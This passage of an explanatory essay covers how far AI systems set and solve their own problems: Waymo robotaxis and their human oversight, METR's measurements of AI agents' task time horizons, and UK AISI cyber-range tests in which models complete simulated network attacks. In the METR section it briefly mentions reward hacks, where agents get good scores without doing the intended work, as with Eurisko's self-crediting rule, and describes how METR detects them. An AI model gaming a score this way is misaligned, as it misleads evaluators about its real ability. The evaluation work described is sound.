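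AM tested its conjectures on more examples, but Lenat decided which of its concepts were worth having, and he already knew most of them from mathematics. Other players tested Eurisko's fleets independently by trying to destroy them.

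## Driverless taxis in city traffic

AM and Eurisko chose many of their own tasks, but they worked inside a computer, where a bad choice wasted little more than time. A driverless taxi chooses much less for itself, since a passenger picks the destination. But it has to work among drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who react to it, and its mistakes can kill them.

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had worked with Autor on routine and non-routine tasks, used driving as an example of work that computers could not take over. In *The New Division of Labor* they described a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to pick out the relevant cars and signals from a background of shopfronts, billboards and trees, and judge what is dangerous. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a computer would need to do this.

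A race in March of that year seemed to support them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The organisers supplied the route, and there was no ordinary traffic. None of the fifteen vehicles that set out finished, and the best covered a little over seven miles.

### From the desert to paid rides

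In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In 2007 six completed a DARPA course on the streets of a disused air base, in traffic with one another and with human drivers. In 2009 Google started a project that later became the company Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 16 years after the failed 2004 race. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund.

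Driverless taxi service grew slowly at first. Waymo (2023) announced in February 2023 that its cars had driven their first million miles without a human driver. Three years later its fleet was driving more than four million miles a week. Its main rival, Cruise, had stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026.

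### How the car decides when to turn

A robotaxi has to perceive what is around it, predict what will happen next and plan a path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distance with laser light to capture the shape of the surroundings. Cameras pick up the colour of traffic lights and the words on signs. Radar measures the speed of objects and works in heavy rain, fog and dust.

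The software cannot predict with certainty what other people will do, so it has to allow for several possibilities. Suppose the taxi is waiting to turn left and an oncoming car is 60 metres away, travelling at 30 miles an hour. That car will reach the junction in about 4.5 seconds, so the taxi should wait if the turn takes 5 seconds. But the other driver may be slowing down to turn as well, which would leave enough time. A pedestrian may also step onto the crossing at the far side of the turn, forcing the taxi to stop in the oncoming car's path. The planning software compares possible paths and speeds against forecasts like these and searches for a combination that makes progress at an acceptably low risk. It repeats this continually, so the taxi can abandon a turn it has just begun.

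Developers once used a separate program for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or reading traffic lights. Waymo has replaced many of these with a few large neural networks. Levy and Murnane were right that people could not write down what a driver knows, but a network can learn much of it from examples.

Waymo also trains and tests its software in a simulator, where the surrounding traffic reacts when the taxi brakes or swerves. The simulator only estimates what would follow each move, whereas a chess program can calculate the exact position after each move, so good results in simulation are weaker evidence of skill than a won game. Waymo therefore keeps some hand-set limits. A second system checks every path the main software proposes and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision.

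People also settle much of the problem before the car sets off. The passenger chooses the destination. Waymo has already mapped the area in detail, and the car uses the maps as another source of information alongside its sensors. The company and its regulators decide which districts and roads the car may use, and in what conditions. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. A Level 4 system needs no human driver inside its domain but may not work outside it.

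These limits can also cause problems. In April 2024 a Waymo car pulled over behind the cones of a closed road in San Francisco, other cars followed it, and six robotaxis got stuck on a freeway ramp. The first car could not reroute because the only available route was the freeway, which Waymo's cars could then use only with a human driver, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). A roadside team had to clear the cars.

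### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with its benchmark for human drivers, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Both figures include all such crashes in which the Waymo car came into contact with another road user or object, whoever was at fault.

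Waymo builds the benchmark from the crashes that police recorded and the miles that people drove in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. Crash rates vary from one part of a city to another, so it gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also adjusts the injury crash rate for unreported crashes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68. This gives a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower than the human rate, not 82 per cent.

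Waymo does not correct the benchmark for serious crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. However, that comparison rests on few cases, since Waymo had about three serious crashes and the benchmark predicts about 58.

The improvement was especially large at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. The intersection category includes left turns like the one Levy and Murnane described.

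Waymo produced these results itself, so an outside study is a useful check. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined written reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*. After removing duplicates and minor incidents such as driving over small debris, they had 736 crashes from several companies. They read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes. Waymo cars with no driver were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles of driving.

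| Crashes per million miles, excluding freeways for human drivers | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024: all crashes worth reporting | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024: injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

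Waymo raises the human figure to include crashes that people did not report, while Teoh and colleagues lower the Waymo figure to exclude crashes that people would not have reported. The two methods still give almost the same result for injuries, so neither adjustment is likely to explain the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. With one fewer, the rate would have been about 48 per cent below the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports an injury crash rate there 84 per cent below its benchmark.

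The study has weaknesses that its larger sample elsewhere does not fix. Judging whether somebody would have called the police is subjective, and the reports often lacked detail. The mileage came from Waymo because the other companies published little or nothing. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues also note that a car is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than human drivers do, since the human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

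### What critics say about the figures

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, objects that nobody has enough data to judge Waymo's record on deaths. He says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that this would take a billion miles. Fatal crashes are rare. Human drivers in the insurance institute's study had about 22 per billion miles, so at the same rate Waymo would have had about six in 271 million. If its cars were no better than people at avoiding fatal crashes, they would still have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time by luck alone. Over a billion miles, the chance of seeing half the expected number or fewer would fall below 1 per cent.

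Koopman's point means that nobody can yet say how many lives the cars would save. It does not undermine the results for injuries, which rest on far more crashes.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in Sataua's *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (2026) that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so a total built up over several years mixes different systems, some of which are no longer on the road. He also thinks the cars will need to be far safer than people if their use is to expand.

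The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. A report from Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire cars and concluded that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a higher rate of serious ones. Miller (2026), who writes the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects that conclusion. Waymo says that public data on taxis and ride-hailing cars are too limited for a reliable comparison across different kinds of crash.

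### What the remote staff do

When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can request help from a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff answer requests from the cars but do not watch them continuously, and that the software can use or reject the advice. In February 2026 about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. They worked from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

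Remote staff cannot prevent a collision that is a second away. A signal typically takes 0.15 seconds each way between a car and the American centres, or 0.25 seconds for centres abroad, and the person then needs time to look and think. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car braked on its own. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services afterwards and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

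Waymo and six other companies refused to tell a US senator how often their cars need remote help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, later used California data to count 161,824 stops for remote help by Waymo cars between July and September 2026, or one for about every 200 miles and four for every 100 rides. The cars do most of their driving without help, but they still stopped for it more than 1,700 times a day across the state.

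The software makes the final decision, but it may rely on a person's answer. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin rightly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The NTSB found that the agent answered "No" and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The agent was in Michigan, so moving Waymo's remote work to the United States would not have prevented the mistake. Senator Markey's office had wondered whether the agent held an American driving licence, since half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad.

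### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into closed lanes. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company stopped freeway rides and updated the software on all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways by themselves. It also made more remote help available in construction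 zones. Public freeway rides began to return on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for testing as well as for rides. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone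 incidents*.

Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order did not apply, but continued testing with people behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

The ban is consistent with the safety figures because the human benchmark leaves out freeways. The figures are also averages over 271 million miles, so thirteen wrong turns into construction zones barely affect them, even though any one of those turns could have killed a road worker.

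Altered roads are hard partly because they make the map wrong. The lane the car expects is closed, and cones may lead across the painted markings. Each site has its own layout, so examples from other sites help only partly. Human drivers can often work out what the road crew intended. Speed makes this worse, since a car at 65 miles an hour covers 29 metres every second. Stopping suddenly on a freeway is also dangerous, so the software has to weigh the risk of stopping against the risk of driving on, and in May it sometimes got this wrong.

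Remote help is a weak safeguard against this kind of mistake, because a car requests advice only when its software detects a difficulty. If the software has not recognised the construction zone, the zone will not trigger a request.

Waymo had a similar experience earlier with school buses. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars after several had passed buses that were picking up or dropping off children. Koopman says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem. In both cases the company could update its whole fleet quickly, but it could not be sure that the update would work on roads where its cars had not yet driven.

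### Driving without a driver, but not without oversight

A taxi with an empty driver's seat can still have human oversight, although nobody is ready to take the wheel. Reimer prefers to call the service "highly automated" because so many people work behind the scenes. A person in the driver's seat does not guarantee oversight either. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee supposed to be watching the road was looking at her phone.

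The passenger sets the problem by choosing a destination, and Waymo and its regulators narrow it by deciding where the car may go. The car has to solve many smaller problems that nobody listed in advance, such as when to turn or how to get round a parked van, but it solves them to reach the destination the passenger chose.

Waymo's engineers define success for the software by deciding how to balance safety, traffic law, progress and comfort, and an automated critic scores the driving against standards of this kind. That definition includes how the software ranks hazards, which the engineers had to change after May. Regulators apply their own test. The DMV acted on a particular failure that kept happening, whereas Waymo emphasises its average crash rate.

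Several people can step in, but none can take over the driving at speed. In May 2026 a couple sat in the back of a Waymo car while it drove through a construction zone with the police in pursuit. Remote staff can give advice when a car signals for help. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules that let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area and require the company to direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also limit where, how fast and in what weather a whole fleet drives.

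A program checks each path before the car takes it, and people check the results afterwards. Waymo's engineers review difficult cases, and federal investigators examine some of the serious ones. Outside researchers depend on the data companies provide. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, but no national rule requires them to report how many miles they drive, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors.

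## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can finish

Researchers can compare robotaxis with human drivers by crashes per million miles, but programming and research have no equally obvious unit. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, proposed measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents and worked out each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

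AI models approach the top score on ordinary tests too quickly for those tests to show a trend over many years. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The language model GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. Leading models then levelled off at around 90 per cent, partly because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Researchers wrote harder tests, but nobody knows how 45 per cent on a hard test compares with 90 per cent on an easier one. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts them all on a single scale, from seconds to weeks.

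### How METR calculates a time horizon

The 2025 study used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a programmer 30 seconds or less, and 97 were problems in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven were machine-learning engineering problems of about eight hours each. Some examples:

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
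|---|---|
| Pick the file that contains a shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing financial trades about 30 times faster without changing what it does | 8 hours |

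Every task came with instructions, any files it needed and a program to score the result, so even the hard tasks were well defined.

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to attempt the tasks. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. The study used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow person from dominating the result. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2½.

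Each agent then makes six separate attempts at each of the same tasks, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff also look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the intended work, as Eurisko's self-crediting rule did.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

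chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b × (log₂H − log₂t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the agent's 50% time horizon, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and e is about 2.718. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the task's length always changes x by the same amount, whether from 1 minute to 2 or from 4 hours to 8. A computer finds the values of H and b that best match the agent's successes and failures.

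Suppose the best fit for an agent is H = 60 minutes and b = 0.6. The curve then gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | x | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.54 | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

At one hour, t equals H, so x is zero and the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or half. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, which lowers x by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The second row gives this agent's 80% time horizon of 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio in their real results.

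The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons varies between models. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. The 80% figure may matter more to anyone relying on the results, because when an agent fails half the time, someone has to check which results are wrong.

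### How to read a horizon

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work without supervision. An agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

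An agent with a two-hour horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance at a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original estimates. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR times are also new to each task, so they have to find out what a maintainer already knows, such as where the software's bugs tend to be. When METR gave contractors some repairs to its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take an experienced employee 7 to 24 minutes. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer.

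### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, could do tasks that take a person about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, 1,500 times as long. The horizon therefore doubled about once every seven months. Kwa and colleagues found that a steady doubling rate fitted the 13 models they tested from this period. They calculated that, if that rate continued, AI would reach a horizon of one month of full-time work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

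In January 2026 METR revised the estimates. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others, which brought the total to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time from 2019 onwards stayed the same, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. Much of the change came from re-measuring old models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the one for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the line between them steeper. METR thought the new set of tasks was better overall, but acknowledged that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it chose.

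The new tasks were soon too easy as well. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an error range from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs plenty of tasks that an agent fails to find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

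METR published another revision on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. They had added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

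If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of seven months gives a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3. A doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) gives 2^2.79, or about 7.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025: models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, January 2026: models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
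| METR, January 2026: models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time soon make a large difference to the forecast. Starting from 12 hours, doubling every seven months would give a horizon of about 130 hours, or three working weeks, after two years. Doubling every 131 days would give about 570 hours, more than three months of full-time work. METR calculated the last two rows from the same set of tasks, so comparing them shows how much the doubling time depends on the starting year.

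### How reliable the numbers are

METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January revision and used estimates, such as expert judgment, for the rest. This matters most for the newest models, because their horizons depend on those tasks. Better timings are hard to collect. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee points out that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

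In the 2025 study, human contractors succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the tasks that take a minute or more. METR used only the successful attempts to calculate how long each task takes people. If someone gives up on a task after ten hours, the recorded time comes only from people who found it easier, and is probably too short.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much these problems matter by recalculating the horizons in several ways. METR had treated each human time as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the error ranges by 14 per cent, and taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling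 time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version.

The growth rate is less sensitive to timing errors than the horizons are. If every recorded time is half what it should be, every model's horizon is also halved, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. Only errors that are proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility METR's published data could not rule out. These people would have finished sooner than a typical professional, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

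METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount, which may not be true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length were. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumed. Increasing the length of task an AI can finish from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

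GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. Models crossed the easy stretch between those dates, so some of that growth may be due more to the tasks than to improvement in the models. This does not explain the later growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased group of people on contrived tasks, and that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He is right that the contractors were not a random sample of programmers, since most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But timing a faster or slower group would mainly have shifted all the horizons together, which would not explain a 1,500-fold increase in them. His objection that the tasks were contrived is harder to answer.

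### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues listed several ways their tasks differed from ordinary work. A program had to be able to score each task, which left little room for judgment about what a good result would be. The agents never had to cooperate or compete with anyone. They seldom had to make a limited resource last, and few tasks carried a penalty for a single mistake.

METR rated its longer tasks on 16 signs of what it called messiness, such as whether the task was novel or the surroundings changed while the agent worked. Among tasks that took people equally long, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, and METR found no sign that progress on the messier ones was levelling off.

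This comparison is reasonable evidence that agents are improving at more than tidy exercises, but it covers a limited range of tasks. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison could not include work that only a person can judge. Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the software's owner, and in a later study METR found that agents' results were substantially worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score.

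METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable task, so an AI might manage days of one kind of work and only minutes of another. Results from real workplaces are lower than METR's chart might lead people to expect. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. This is a strong objection to reading the horizon as a forecast for a whole job, which METR also warns against.

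### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

The November 2026 update included tasks that required more judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Designing an evaluation is much closer to defining a problem than fixing a bug is, because the designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, think of tasks that would reveal it and decide what counts as success. METR's staff had done all of this for the time-horizon tasks.

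METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR described the performance of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if the bar was a minimum standard, since a competent design may still measure something METR's staff don't need to know.

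In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task only required them to tell better arguments from worse ones, not to produce anything original. This weakness could also hold back an agent doing research, because it has to decide which of its own ideas to drop.

Skills like these are harder to train than coding because no program can check whether an evaluation is worth running. The results are also much less precise than a time horizon because the labels have no unit. The step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" took about a year, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from that or compare it with the growth on software tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has accepted a professorship at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative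 evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short.

### What a 1 per cent speedup costs

METR tried a different measure in July 2026. Tasks in the time-horizon set usually end in success or failure, but much research consists of making small improvements, and an agent can keep spending money on these indefinitely. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what people and agents must spend to achieve the same gain. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and agents cost the same.

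Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1 per cent of improvement, while an agent gains 0.8 per cent for its first $500 and nothing after that. People would need $2,000 to match the agent's gain. The agent achieves more on any budget between $500 and $2,000, and people achieve more above that, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,000.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same hardware, and only the training method can change. Between May 2024 and METR's study, 82 successive improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent of extra speed. At $150 an hour, that comes to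 roughly $2,500, a figure METR called very uncertain.

Six AI models then worked on the problem separately, each with up to $10,000 per run to spend on computing and on running the model. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

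This result is surprisingly weak for a task that can be scored with a stopwatch. The agents had a clear goal and could measure every attempt, but they lacked enough ideas worth trying. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of their ideas could in principle go into the project but that many were not very original, although he praised one clever low-level change by GPT-5.5. People also struggled to find good ideas, and the contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ones that did not work.

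The agents also started from the record set in March 2026, after people had already made the easier improvements. If the $2,500 reflects the average cost over the whole contest, people would probably have to pay more for the next 1 per cent, and the agents would compare better than they seem to. One contest cannot show how agents would do on research in general, and newer models have since come out. But the result suggests that automatic scoring is not enough to make a research problem easy for an agent. The agent also has to find the few changes worth testing, which is a large part of research taste.

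### Who set and scored the tasks

METR's staff and the researchers whose tasks they borrowed set the problems. The organisers of the speedrun contest set its goal and let the agents choose their methods. The evaluation-design task was the only one in which a model had to decide what problem somebody else should solve, and METR had still asked for an evaluation.

People also defined success. For most tasks, they wrote a scoring program in advance and set a pass mark where a result could be partly right. The measure for the speedrun was training time, and METR's researchers judged the evaluation designs.

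An agent works through each attempt without human guidance. Staff can stop or restart a run, and often have to when the equipment breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. They have little other reason to intervene, because a failed attempt in a test environment normally does no real harm.

Programs score the attempts first. METR's staff, language models and keyword searches then pick out runs that may contain reward hacks, and several people review those runs before METR settles the score. METR also corrected or removed tasks in the January revision because their instructions were confusing, their scoring programs contained errors, or agents could too easily pass them by cheating.

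## AI agents in computer networks: success in tests and mistakes on real systems

A failed attempt at one of METR's tasks normally did no harm, but an agent on a company's computer network could delete records or expose customers' data. A network is also a complex system, whose machines, accounts and services depend on one another.

Researchers test agents on simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, builds its own. AISI says that in its earlier ranges, experts arranged machines, services and weaknesses so that each step of an attack led to the next.

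The agent starts on one computer with a goal, such as retrieving a secret from another machine. It has to find out which machines exist, what they are for and which accounts can reach them, and then decide which lead to follow. It may spend two hours on a lead that proves useless, or find a detail in the first hour that becomes useful only in the tenth. Unlike Deep Blue, an agent in a network often has to try an action to learn its effect.

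### From a small network to a hardened one

In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' cybersecurity exercises, AISI said in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is nearly sixfold growth in a year, compared with less than threefold at the eight-month doubling time AISI had estimated three months earlier.

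In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company. The Decoder reported that the network had about 20 machines. The attack took 32 steps, and AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

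The Last Ones had weak defences and nobody defending it. The model was also not penalised for setting off alerts, AISI noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The new range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research and has stronger controls and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not deliberately build in a route through it. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

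AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the numbers of runs come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

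| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100 per cent, since a model with a rate of 78 per cent would do as well about one time in 20. Even 78 per cent would be far better than Mythos Preview's record on a much easier network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had led AISI's July comparison of models on The Last Ones.

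AISI told the models only that they had to take control of the research part of the network and prove it by supplying one piece of secret data. This gave them both the goal and the measure of success, but they had to break the goal into a long series of smaller problems themselves. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

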